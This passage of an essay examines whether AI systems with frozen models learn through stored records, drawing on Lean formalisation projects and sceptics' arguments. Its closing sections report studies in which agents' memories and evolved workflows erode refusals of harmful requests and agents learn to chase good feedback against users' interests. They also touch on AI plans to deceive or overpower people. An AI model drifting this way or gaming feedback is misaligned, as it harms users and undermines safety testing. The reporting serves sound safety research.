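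Nobody has run the fair comparison, which would give the same model the same budget but no shared record. The closest is Anthropic's first attempts, which failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Those attempts still contributed about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the same models succeeded once they had Prove2Me, but Anthropic doesn't say in its own account that the model stayed the same.

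It is also hard to tell what caused the results of other projects on the platform. Six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalised a textbook in 13 days and wrote about as much Lean as an earlier project with 30,000 agents had written for a different book. Chen and colleagues point out that the six agents had both newer models and a better platform, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

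### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

People did little of the mathematics during the run. According to the log in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other Lean. They sometimes commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. But the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier human-led projects. The system had to work out how to express a known proof in Lean, including many steps that human authors leave out, rather than discover a proof itself.

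The log includes a case of one result helping with another. On the tenth day, an agent finished a step in 2 hours and 16 minutes that the team had expected to take weeks. The agent attributed this to a proof it had written earlier in the run, which it said already contained the hardest part "in disguise". The time saved is uncertain because the team's estimates were poor. On the morning of the fifth day, for example, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and the agents finished it that evening.

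The agents made mistakes in statements as well as in proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but an agent may spend hours trying to prove something false, or prove something other than what it intended. Other agents usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma after wrongly arguing that a certain case would work, and another agent found the counterexample by calculating that case. A false lemma wastes time, but it can't make the final theorem false, because Lean won't accept a proof of the lemma.

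A mistake in the goal would be more serious, since Lean would accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Prove2Me has a person check each project's goal, definitions and main milestones, and leaves the thousands of lemmas in between to the agents. To make the person's check easier, an agent that hasn't seen the original source translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics for the person to compare with the source.

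Even an almost exact scorer can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a version of Lean accepting a bogus proof a few lines long. To avoid relying on a single program, Anthropic's team had recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, built them as one project, and run a separately written checker on the whole proof, which accepted every part.

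### Twenty-four days on finite simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version in October. Dozens of agents produced its roughly 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

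Axiom's staff were more involved than Anthropic's. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents and gave them an initial blueprint. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published this blueprint in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. It divides the proof into 108 milestones and draws on 139 papers and books. The project page credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematical contributions.

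The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more significant. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to a Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in Walter's 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom repaired the gap with a new theorem, working with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and building on a theory Solomon published in 1976. The project therefore produced some new mathematics as well as a translation.

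FormaTheoria, a separate project on the same classification, shows how deeply such results can build on each other. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that a team led from Tsinghua University used FormaTheoria to formalise four major theorems in about seven months, each building on the ones before. The proof of the last theorem contains 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependence has 458 levels. By comparison, the best programs in Pelleriti and colleagues' evolutionary runs were typically only four to six generations from the start.

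That is accumulation in the strict sense, because later proofs use earlier ones and would fail without them. The record lasted much longer than any model's working memory. FormaTheoria's longest run took just over nine days, and the system had to compress its information hundreds of times. FormaTheoria also records failed approaches so that agents don't repeat them, which the evolutionary coding systems mostly didn't do.

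### A larger library or better provers

These teams ended with far more proved theorems than they started with, but that doesn't mean the agents got better at proving them. Wiles's proof depended on a theorem that Kenneth Ribet had published in 1990, but having that theorem available didn't make Wiles a more skilful mathematician.

Let $p(s \mid L)$ be the chance that an agent proves statement $s$ in one attempt when it has access to library $L$. A larger library raises this chance for statements whose proofs can use something in it. Better skill would also raise it for statements that need nothing from the library. One could test for skill by giving two teams with the same model a set of theorems unrelated to an earlier project, with one team starting fresh and the other using the notes and working methods it developed during that project.

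Neither of Anthropic's accounts of the August run reports such a test. The number of proved theorems rose from about 2,100 on the second day to more than 10,000 on the sixth and about 30,300 at the end, so the average rate doubled after the sixth day, from roughly 2,000 a day to 4,000. The increase could have come from better provers, a more useful library, easier statements, or more open statements for agents to work on at once. Prove2Me lets agents share lessons as well as proofs, but Chen and colleagues say it "remains open" how such agents can learn continually from each other.

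The evidence therefore shows that the agents accumulated results, but doesn't establish that their skill improved. The library still counts as learning by Doyle's rule, because deriving its contents again would take billions of tokens. The gains also transfer, but mainly to theorems whose proofs can use the library.

It isn't certain that the weights stayed frozen in either run. Anthropic attributes its run to one internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, but doesn't say whether that model stayed unchanged for all 11 days. It is also unclear whether Axiom's agents used the same weights for 24 days. A checked lemma remains available whichever model wrote it, but if a team got better at proving, a mid-run update to the model could be the reason.

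A second run on Fermat's Last Theorem shows how results can pass from one project to the next. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. The new proof used a third as many output tokens as the first and was a seventh as long.

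The second team started with 47 lemmas from the first proof, the definitions it needed, and a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. The lemmas were a tiny part of the original library, but the team knew from the milestones which route to take. It also had a newer model and many more agents. With so many changes at once, we can't tell from the speed-up how much the earlier work helped.

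The first library would have been hard to reuse in full anyway, since a record can hold a huge number of correct results and still be a poor starting point for new work. Anthropic asked Claude to assess the library, and Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. When Lean and Mathlib moved to newer versions, 19% of the main proof files needed individual repair.

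Because of this sort of problem, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* against formalising everything as fast as possible. They support large-scale formalisation but think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a library designed for reuse. The library covers a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages in some 16 million lines, and people and agents can import its theorems into new proofs.

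### Machine-learning research as a harder case

Scoring is much less reliable in research on AI itself. To test a new training method, an agent has to train a model with it, which takes time and money. The result also varies from run to run because training starts from random weights.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is a simple loop for such work. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, runs the training and checks the test score. If the score improved, the agent keeps the new code, and otherwise it goes back to the old version. The loop is close to Hill Sampling with one candidate per round. Each change starts from the best code so far, so earlier results affect later attempts and gains can accumulate.

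Errors can accumulate too. Suppose the agent tries 100 changes that make no real difference, and each score is the same true value plus random noise. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Counting the original code as the first, the expected number of changes that the loop keeps is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{101} \approx 4.2$$

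The loop would report about four improvements, all due to luck. If the noise were normally distributed, the best score would also be about 2.5 standard deviations too good. A later change with a real benefit of one standard deviation would then have only about a 7% chance of beating it. Repeating each measurement several times reduces the problem, but fewer ideas can then be tested for the same money. Lean doesn't have this trade-off, because checking a valid proof twice gives the same answer.

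Whether autoresearch beats independent attempts depends on how large the real gains are compared with this noise. A fair test would give independent attempts the same computing budget as autoresearch, with each attempt making a separate change to the original code, and then retrain the best version from each method several times. Whether the gains transfer needs a separate test, because a change that helps a small model in a short training run may not help a large model in a long one.

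Inventing a new method is harder than making a series of small changes. The Fermat agents had a published proof to follow, while an agent looking for a new training method has to find the idea itself.

It is also hard to tell whether such an agent has learned anything from its experiments. If the model's training data included a good method, the agent could do well just by reproducing it. A fair trial would use a problem whose best known solution is not in that data, and would check whether the agent's earlier experiments improve its later ones.

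In a shared record, an overstated result could do more harm than a failed experiment. Lean checks a theorem's proof before the theorem enters a library, but a research team's notes might well include a false conclusion because its author was confident, and later agents would then plan their experiments around it.

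## Whether learning by the system answers the sceptics

The usual argument that AI systems with frozen weights can't learn has three steps:

1. A language model's weights stay the same while people use it.
2. So the model is the same after a task as it was before.
3. So an AI system built on that model does not learn from the task.

The first step is true by the definition of "frozen", and the second follows from it. The third does not follow, because it draws a conclusion about the whole system from a fact about one part. For example, a population of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic even though each surviving bacterium keeps the genes it had. In Lin and colleagues' notation, what a system does depends on both the model $M$ and the stored state $S$, and $S$ can change while $M$ stays fixed.

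The argument also needs the premise that nothing stored outside the weights can produce the improvement in question. This is false for some improvements. FunSearch's packing rule and ReasoningBank's notes both raised scores on new problems while the weights stayed fixed. Most sceptics would accept this and defend the narrower premise that a record can't replace changes to the weights for the kinds of learning that matter most, such as becoming an expert or getting good at a job.

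Sutton sometimes seems to rely on the shorter argument. Patel pointed out in their interview that a model working on a mathematics problem will notice that its approach is wrong and start again with another. Sutton replied that these models don't change when something unexpected happens, and that learning would require an adjustment. But the failed approach is now part of the model's input and affects what the model writes next, which is an adjustment unless only changes to the weights count as one.

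### Learning without a low ceiling

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks people who work on language models have made continual learning sound too easy by treating it as a problem of losing track of information, which longer context windows or better notes would solve. His examples of continual learners are the human brain, a program that learned to play Atari games, and AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. All three acquire new ways of thinking about their world as well as new facts. They can start from almost nothing, build on what they have learned, reach expert level, and discover things nobody has shown them.

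A 15-year-old might spend 20 years becoming a world expert in some field. Byrnes argues that no system of notes, however good or often consulted, could replace those years. Likewise, no text would make GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, perform like GPT-5.

Byrnes also borrows a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If we sealed a country of human geniuses in a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years, we would find new sciences and new schools of philosophy when we opened it. Byrnes asks whether language models could do the same. He considers a simpler case, in which a frozen model is given a giant textbook in its context window on a whole new science, very different from anything in its training data. He is confident that the model could not understand the science, criticise it and build on it. If he is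 right, longer context windows won't be enough for a sealed country of language models to do what the humans did. He allows that future models might match what human geniuses could do in a minute.

How convincing these thought experiments are depends on whether the reader shares his intuitions. GPT-2 can't use an advanced textbook, but it can barely follow simple instructions, so we can't infer from its failure where the limit is for a much better reader. The 15-year-old differs from a language model in two ways that matter. She can keep only a few things in mind at once, while the model can have the entire book in its context. She also hasn't already studied most of the other sciences, as the model has.

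Byrnes also has a more technical argument. Suppose we train the kind of network used in language models to predict the Atari program's moves as it goes from random play to mastery, and then freeze the network. To continue the learning from there, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another program's weights without changing its own, which he thinks is practically impossible. In the same way, a model might imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an introductory subject, but not the process of learning it, at least not well enough to imitate years of work in a field that didn't exist when the model was trained.

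That seems right about a model that has to do all the learning by reading. But an agent with a computer could write a program that learns Atari games and run it. The new program's weights would change while the language model's stayed frozen, and the trained program would become part of the system's record. Byrnes's argument is compatible with this, since he says the practical way to get the results of a large learning algorithm is to run it. He also says he is making a narrow point, and doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence.

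### Saxophone pupils and new employees

In Patel's best-known argument, a pupil tries to play the saxophone. As soon as she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. In Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, the pupils write the notes themselves and there are infinitely many beginners. Patel says that no text they wrote would let the next pupil play well at the first try. He argues that the experience has to go into the brain at some point, and he expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

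Patel is surely right that written notes can't replace the trained lips, breath and fingers a saxophonist needs, but the saxophone is close to the worst case for notes. Much office work produces text or code, so a note can contain a finished piece of the work. Agents can also leave tools for their successors, while the pupils in Patel's example may leave only notes. A tool can make up for a missing skill, as a player piano lets a beginner produce a piece she couldn't play from instructions. But each piano roll plays only one piece, and Patel wants an employee who can handle varied requests.

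His own work provides a more typical example. When he co-writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs and improve after he has rewritten some of them, but the improvement is gone by the next session. He also describes the coding agent Claude Code undoing an optimisation they had worked hard to find together. The agent had condensed the session into a summary that left out the reason for the optimisation. A better summary would have prevented that mistake. But whoever writes the summary has to guess which reasons will matter later, and some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as a video editor's sense of what will interest an audience.

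Sutton wants a system to learn from its own actions and their consequences for as long as it exists. In his view, language models learn from examples of what people did, and in ordinary use they get no feedback on whether they said the right thing. This is a fair description of a plain chatbot, but a generate-and-select system gets that feedback from its scorer. By Sutton's criterion, AlphaEvolve learns from experience even though the model inside it doesn't. He might not be impressed by a mathematical example, since he thinks that working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning and that the empirical world has to be learned. An agent's notes on how a shopping site responded to its searches would be closer to what he means.

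He also relies on what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about one company and its clients. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the page for a 2026 podcast, reports that the two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. The hypothesis is a good reason to want systems that learn in use, but it doesn't settle where they should store what they learn. If a client dislikes phone calls, the system can easily record that in a note, which the client's account manager can read and correct.

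Sutton would put such knowledge in the weights. But he also told Patel that nothing in gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, makes a network generalise well. So unfreezing the weights and training them with today's methods would not satisfy him either.

### How many trials a system needs

People often learn from a handful of examples, while FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its model. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, describes intelligence as sample efficiency, or how little data someone needs to work competently in a field. He isn't sure that AI training has become much more efficient in recent years, and suspects that developers have mostly supplied more and better data. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial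 model in Excel. He argues that this would make little sense if they were about to have a system that learns as people do.

Most of this criticism concerns training the weights, and systems that learn through written records need less experience. GEPA needed far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning, and ReasoningBank can write a lesson after a single failure. A reader commenting on Patel's essay argues that human learning should be compared with in-context learning, which can work from a few examples or even one. This is reasonable, but in-context learning is so quick only because of the model's enormous prior training. An adult who learns a new card game in ten minutes also relies on long preparation, but on much less of it than the model had.

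Inefficiency matters more when trials are slow or failures do more harm. A failed cap-set program wastes a little computer time, but a failed approach to a client may lose the client. In an example Patel put to Sutton, a startup founder may wait ten years to find out whether the company succeeded. A method that needs a thousand trials is useless in such cases unless the system can practise in a realistic simulation. Inefficiency therefore limits which tasks a system can learn, but it doesn't show that the system can't learn. Natural selection, for example, is extremely inefficient, yet it produced the brains that Byrnes takes as his model.

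Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that the gaps between AI and human learning are of degree. He identified two. AI systems are worse at judging whether their own work went well, especially when they are being optimised to get a good judgement, and they learn less from each experience. Both are improving, he said, and large amounts of computing can partly make up for them. He put the computing done by a human brain over a lifetime at perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and expected training runs of $10^{27}$ soon. The ratio is

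$$\frac{10^{27}}{3 \times 10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300$$

so a learner that got 3,300 times less out of each operation could still learn as much as one person does in a lifetime. This counts only computing, however. No amount of it will provide more experience of a client whom the system has met twice.

Greenblatt was mainly defending reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. He argued that people learn on the job largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that an AI could do the same. His reply therefore supports AI systems in general more than systems with a frozen model, though he also thought it plausible that better continual learning would come from extending in-context learning.

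### Learning, but not as people do

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert rejects the comparison with people altogether. He expects systems built on language models to learn continually, but not in the way humans do. As he puts it, the industry has stopped trying to build a bird and is trying to turn the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737. He thinks models already pick up context quickly, and that ordinary progress will eventually produce something we can't distinguish from human learning on the job.

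Lambert is right that a machine can learn without learning as people do, but that doesn't answer Patel's complaint, which is about results. If a system can't do what people need, it is no defence that it was never meant to learn as they do. Patel still employs a human to tidy up transcripts because the human gets better at it and the model does not.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how such results might be achieved without a theoretical breakthrough. After each task, the model writes short memories, such as "this company prefers German", which stay in its context window permanently, and longer documentation, which goes into files it can look up. The essay says this doesn't yet work very well because, to write a good memory, the model must work out what information a fresh copy of itself will lack and predict how that copy will interpret the note. Developers could train this skill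 directly by having one copy write notes and rewarding it according to how well other copies perform with them.

The essay's arithmetic is simple. A context window holds a million tokens, and a task needs half of them. Ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of new memories from each, will fill the other half in

$$\frac{500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

By then the developer may have released a better model, which can take over the memories and condense them. Patel made a similar case in June 2026, though it persuaded him only briefly. People often say that employees take six months to become productive, and he asked what would happen if those six months fitted into the context window. At 10,000 tokens a day, 125 working days of memories come to 1.25 million tokens. With half a million for the current task, the total is 1.75 million, less than the two million that Gemini 1.5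 Pro could already take in.

At least for notes, finding space is therefore less of an obstacle than using them well, since ReasoningBank's results got worse when its agent read notes from more than one earlier task. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also separates having the right information from becoming more intelligent, and leaves gains in intelligence, which Byrnes would insist on, to the next model. That may be enough for a company that gets a new model every few months, but it is no reason to think that one frozen model could develop a new science over 100 years.

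In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Andrew Lampinen, who studies learning in people and machines, says researchers have worried too much about catastrophic forgetting. Large models that have already had broad training suffer much less from it than the small networks in older experiments. He thinks the weakness is a lack of cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts will learn the next one faster, and it may in turn improve her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, yet they do not learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as one might expect after so much practice.

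This criticism is more useful than the claim that frozen models can't learn, because it applies to trained weights as well as to written notes. Lampinen thinks that notes, retrieval and occasional training on the contents of the context window may together be enough, but he also takes seriously the possibility that something more fundamental has to change. In a language model, a sharp boundary separates the context window from the weights, whereas animals' memory systems overlap, and changes in the connections between neurons can last from milliseconds to a lifetime.

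### One frozen reader for the whole record

The objections of Byrnes, Patel and Lampinen suggest a general problem for the claim that the system learns even though its model doesn't. The record may grow for years, but the same frozen model has to read it, and writing down an idea won't help if the model can't understand it. The system's progress might then stop at the limit of what the model can understand, however much the system stores.

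The number of possible texts is not a limit, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of a million could receive $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ different inputs. The dispute is about which abilities those inputs can bring about. Sceptics hold that no input will turn a frozen model into, say, an expert in a new science.

In principle, a system can do more than the frozen model that reads its memory could do alone. A clerk who can follow simple instructions and write on an endless supply of paper can carry out any computation, even one whose purpose the clerk does not understand. But this could take longer than the age of the universe, so we can infer little from the argument about what systems can do in practice.

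Systems have a more practical way around their reader, because much of a good record is there to be run or relied on rather than understood. An agent can call a trained network without knowing what any of its weights do. It can use a theorem after reading only the statement, because Lean has checked the proof. A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose that a model uses each unfamiliar idea correctly 99% of the time, and that a result depends on a chain of 458 ideas, the length of the longest chain in FormaTheoria's last proof. If the model had to get the whole chain right at once, with no checks, it would succeed with probability

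$$0.99^{458} \approx 0.01$$

If every earlier result has been checked and the next step uses only five of them, each with a 0.99 chance of being correct, the probability that all five are correct is $0.99^5$, or about 0.95. Where no reliable checker exists, as in most of business and much of science, errors can build up from one step to the next.

A system can't delegate everything, though. Something has to decide which problem to attack next, notice that two results are connected, and see that a new definition would make a subject simpler. In existing systems, the frozen model does this, so a cap would appear there first. The record would keep growing, but it would fill with variations on ideas the model already had.

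Human brains have evolved little in tens of thousands of years, yet with the help of the written record we have gone from farming to particle physics. This is weaker evidence against such a cap than it first seems, because each generation spends some 20 years learning from that record, and the learning changes their brains. A frozen model's training ended before any of the new record existed, and using the record doesn't change the model. The crux is how far the record can move from what the model learned in training before the model can no longer use it.

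### What would reveal a cap

If the model's ability to use its record is the limit, a better model should gain more from the same record. One could test this by running an old and a new model, each with an empty record and with the record that the old model built up. The Darwin Gödel Machine includes one such comparison. On SWE-bench, its evolved scaffold added 30 points to the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had produced it, and 40.5 points to that of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This suggests that the older model could not make full use of what it had built. GEPA's results suggest otherwise, since its prompts helped GPT-4.1 Mini about as much as they helped the weaker model that had produced them. Neither experiment ran long enough to reach a firm ceiling. If the model did impose a ceiling that mattered, the old model would stop improving even with more attempts and a larger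 record, while a new model with the same record would immediately start improving again.

Researchers could also turn Byrnes's textbook into an experiment. They could invent a formal subject whose definitions build on one another, write the textbook, and set problems that depend on two layers of definitions, then ten, then fifty. They would give one copy of a model the book in its context window and train another copy on it. If only the copy with the book in its context window fails as the layers increase, that would be good evidence for the cap. If both fail, the frozen weights aren't the problem. FormaTheoria's chain of 458 levels can't settle the matter, because human mathematicians had already worked out the main concepts and the model's training data probably included many of them.

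Existing comparisons of notes and weights are much rougher. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, written lessons did badly when the subject kept changing, which favours the sceptics. But when agents had to carry out a chain of dependent actions in a simulated Gmail, success fell nearly to zero by ten steps for both a model with a written playbook and a smaller one with trained weights. The trained model completed 6.7% of the ten-step chains.

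The most direct test of Patel's claim uses a board game. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, Ou and Burnham (2026) had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated game about exploring a wilderness. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the research group chose the game because few people play it, so models probably haven't memorised it. The models can also take notes between games. Over 30 games, they did not improve and scored far below expert humans. Since they had plenty of room to improve and could record what they learned, this result clearly favours the sceptics. It doesn't show whether the models wrote poor notes or failed to use good ones.

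By October, according to Epoch AI's update, GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the researchers then banned. This result alone doesn't show whether the model improved with practice. It may have been strong enough to spot the card in its first game, or it may have learned by discovering the card in, say, its tenth game and using it from then on. AI Engineer (2026), in notes on a conference talk about measuring continual learning, warns that total scores combine a system's starting strength with its gain, and recommends separating the two.

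Some measurements do show agents improving as they work. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* followed agents through long tasks and found that their average performance very closely fits a log-sigmoid curve, an S-shape that eventually levels off. A cap on learning could explain the levelling off, but so could agents approaching the highest possible score. Across several generations of leading models, the speed of this learning doubled roughly every three months. That fits Greenblatt's view that the gaps are of degree. It also means that much of the improvement comes from new models, whose weights other people trained, so a system that keeps its old model will miss that improvement.

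### The Chinese room

Philosophers have argued about a similar question since 1980, when John Searle published *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to return answers as good as a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word. He concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand language either. According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and scraps of paper, and the whole system does understand Chinese.

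The frozen model corresponds to Searle in the room, and the record corresponds to the book and the paper. Anyone who says that AlphaEvolve learns while Gemini stays the same is giving a version of the systems reply, which is easier to defend here than in the original debate. Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect and asks whether there is any understanding behind them, so better answers could not change his mind. But learning, in Simon's and Mitchell's sense, is an improvement in performance, and we can measure the performance of a whole system.

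Searle answered the systems reply by supposing that he memorised the entire rule book and did all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The equivalent step for a model would be to absorb its record into its weights. If it then did the job better without the notes, Patel and Sutton would agree that it had learned. Searle's rejoinder therefore doesn't support their position. They predict that the room will give worse answers, which Searle never claimed.

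### Words and predictions

Part of the dispute is only about the word "learn". Someone who reserves it for changes inside a neural network and someone who applies it to a whole system can agree on every fact about FunSearch. Byrnes seems to recognise this. When a reader asked whether a database of newly acquired facts would count as continual learning, he said it wasn't what he meant by "real" continual learning, but people could call it whatever they liked. Sutton's remark that a model does not change when surprised is also mostly about words, unless he can name something the system will fail to do as a result.

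The rest can be tested.

| Claim | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patel: notes can't make a newcomer proficient at the first try | Give a fresh copy of a frozen model the notes from many earlier attempts at an unfamiliar job | Its first attempt is as good as an experienced worker's |
| Byrnes: a frozen model can't build on a wholly new science from a textbook | Invent a subject and set problems of increasing depth | The model solves deep problems and proves useful new results |
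| Sutton: what a system learns in use belongs in its weights | Put two copies of a model in the same job for months, one with notes and one with training, at equal cost | The copy with notes keeps up |
| Lampinen: cumulative transfer is the weak point | Teach a system one related field after another | Each field takes less experience than the last |

Results could well differ between jobs. Notes may be enough for handling a client's accounts but not for learning to edit video, and a single verdict on "AI systems" would hide this difference. Lampinen adds that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model may still be the one that finds something new in it.

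In June 2025, Patel also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that after six months understands his channel and his taste as well as a human editor would. The forecast does not mention weights, so a frozen model with very good notes could fulfil it by passing that test, which would show that his argument about the saxophone was wrong.

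## What system-level learning changes in arguments about AI danger

Byrnes does not conclude from his argument about textbooks that an AI system can't be very dangerous if it can't learn on the job. Someone might conclude this by reasoning that a system could outmanoeuvre people only by mastering situations its developers never trained it for, and that a frozen model would start as a beginner in each one.

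An AI system can cause harm without learning in use, because its model may already have a dangerous skill when training ends. The sceptics' argument only covers skills that training didn't supply, and FunSearch and ReasoningBank gained some of those while their models stayed fixed.

How far the inference holds therefore depends on the task. A generate-and-select system can learn a task in use only if its scorer tracks the real goal. Otherwise, the system will get better at something else. Trials also have to be repeatable and use few resources, because the system learns from a large number of failures. The record of trials has to persist so that later trials can build on earlier ones.

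### Fast tests and a single slow trial

Suppose an agent writes programs to compress a museum's scanned photographs without losing any detail. A scorer unpacks the files, checks that every picture is identical to the original and measures the space saved. Each attempt takes 10 seconds. If a good program needs 20 improvements, one after another, and each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of making the next one, the agent needs about $20/0.01 = 2{,}000$ attempts, or about five and a half hours. The agent can therefore get better at this task even though its weights are frozen.

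The museum also wants to bury a time capsule with a letter that people can still read in 100 years, and asks the agent to choose the paper, ink and container. Each attempt would take a century to score, so at the same rate of progress, 2,000 attempts in sequence would take 200,000 years. Burying 1,000 different capsules at once would cut this to about 2,000 years, because each century would almost certainly produce one improvement, but no capsule could benefit from the results of others in its batch.

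The inference is much better for the capsule. The agent has to rely on what its model already knows, although that may be enough, since archivists have written a lot about paper. It could also heat samples in an oven to age them faster, so that trials take weeks instead of a century. But the scorer would then be measuring survival in an oven, and the agent might choose a paper that withstands heat but rots in damp soil. Simulations often make trials faster but the score less faithful to the goal.

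Like the capsule, a plan to deceive or overpower people gets few trials. A failed attempt puts people on their guard, which changes the problem. The sceptics have a stronger case here than they do with compression. But a large task usually contains smaller ones with fast tests, such as writing software, and a system can practise those separately. Agents can also share the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into a security incident at OpenAI, found that many agents building on one another's work reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

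### Testing the model and testing the system

Before releasing a model, developers commonly give it harmful requests and measure how often it refuses. This tests the pair $(M, S_0)$, where $M$ is the model and $S_0$ is the stored state on the day of the test, which is often empty. Months later, customers are using $(M, S_t)$, where $S_t$ is the stored state by then. The test result may not apply to this new pair, even though $M$ is the same.

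Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give good reasons to doubt this. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's self-improvement goes wrong in unintended ways, which can happen without an attacker. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). The memory, tool and workflow experiments left the weights fixed.

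In one memory experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies. The team then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. In the workflow experiment, a search program ran for 20 rounds to find the sequence of steps that best helped a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, solve programming exercises. The last column of the table shows the results after the team added a short warning to the evolved agent's instructions.

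| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory result is striking because the strategies came from routine bug-fixing. We can't tell from this comparison whether the advice itself weakened the refusals or whether any long text about coding would have done so. That makes little difference to anyone relying on the original test, because the agent refused almost everything when it passed that test and about half when it was in use.

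The winning workflow looked harmless. It had the model answer three times independently, and a final step combined the answers. Shao and colleagues found that this step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which was sometimes the more harmful one. Simple arithmetic suggests a further reason for the drop. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time and the final step ignores a refusal whenever it has another answer, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

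$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is close to the measured 5.6%. Refusals of the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the match is only rough, but repeated sampling alone could plausibly explain most of the drop.

In another experiment, the scorer did not track the real goal. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, they gave an agent a memory of past actions and the feedback those actions had received, then a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned good feedback but worked against the user or the business. Without the memory, they never did. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the result shows that models can fail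 this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it with ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until conversation 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Between conversations 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A safety test after conversation 50 would have given no warning. When they trained the weights of other models instead, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

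Frequent retesting would help, but it is expensive to do well. An agent that misbehaves on 10% of requests will pass a ten-request test about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of requests, a tester needs about 300 of them, because

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

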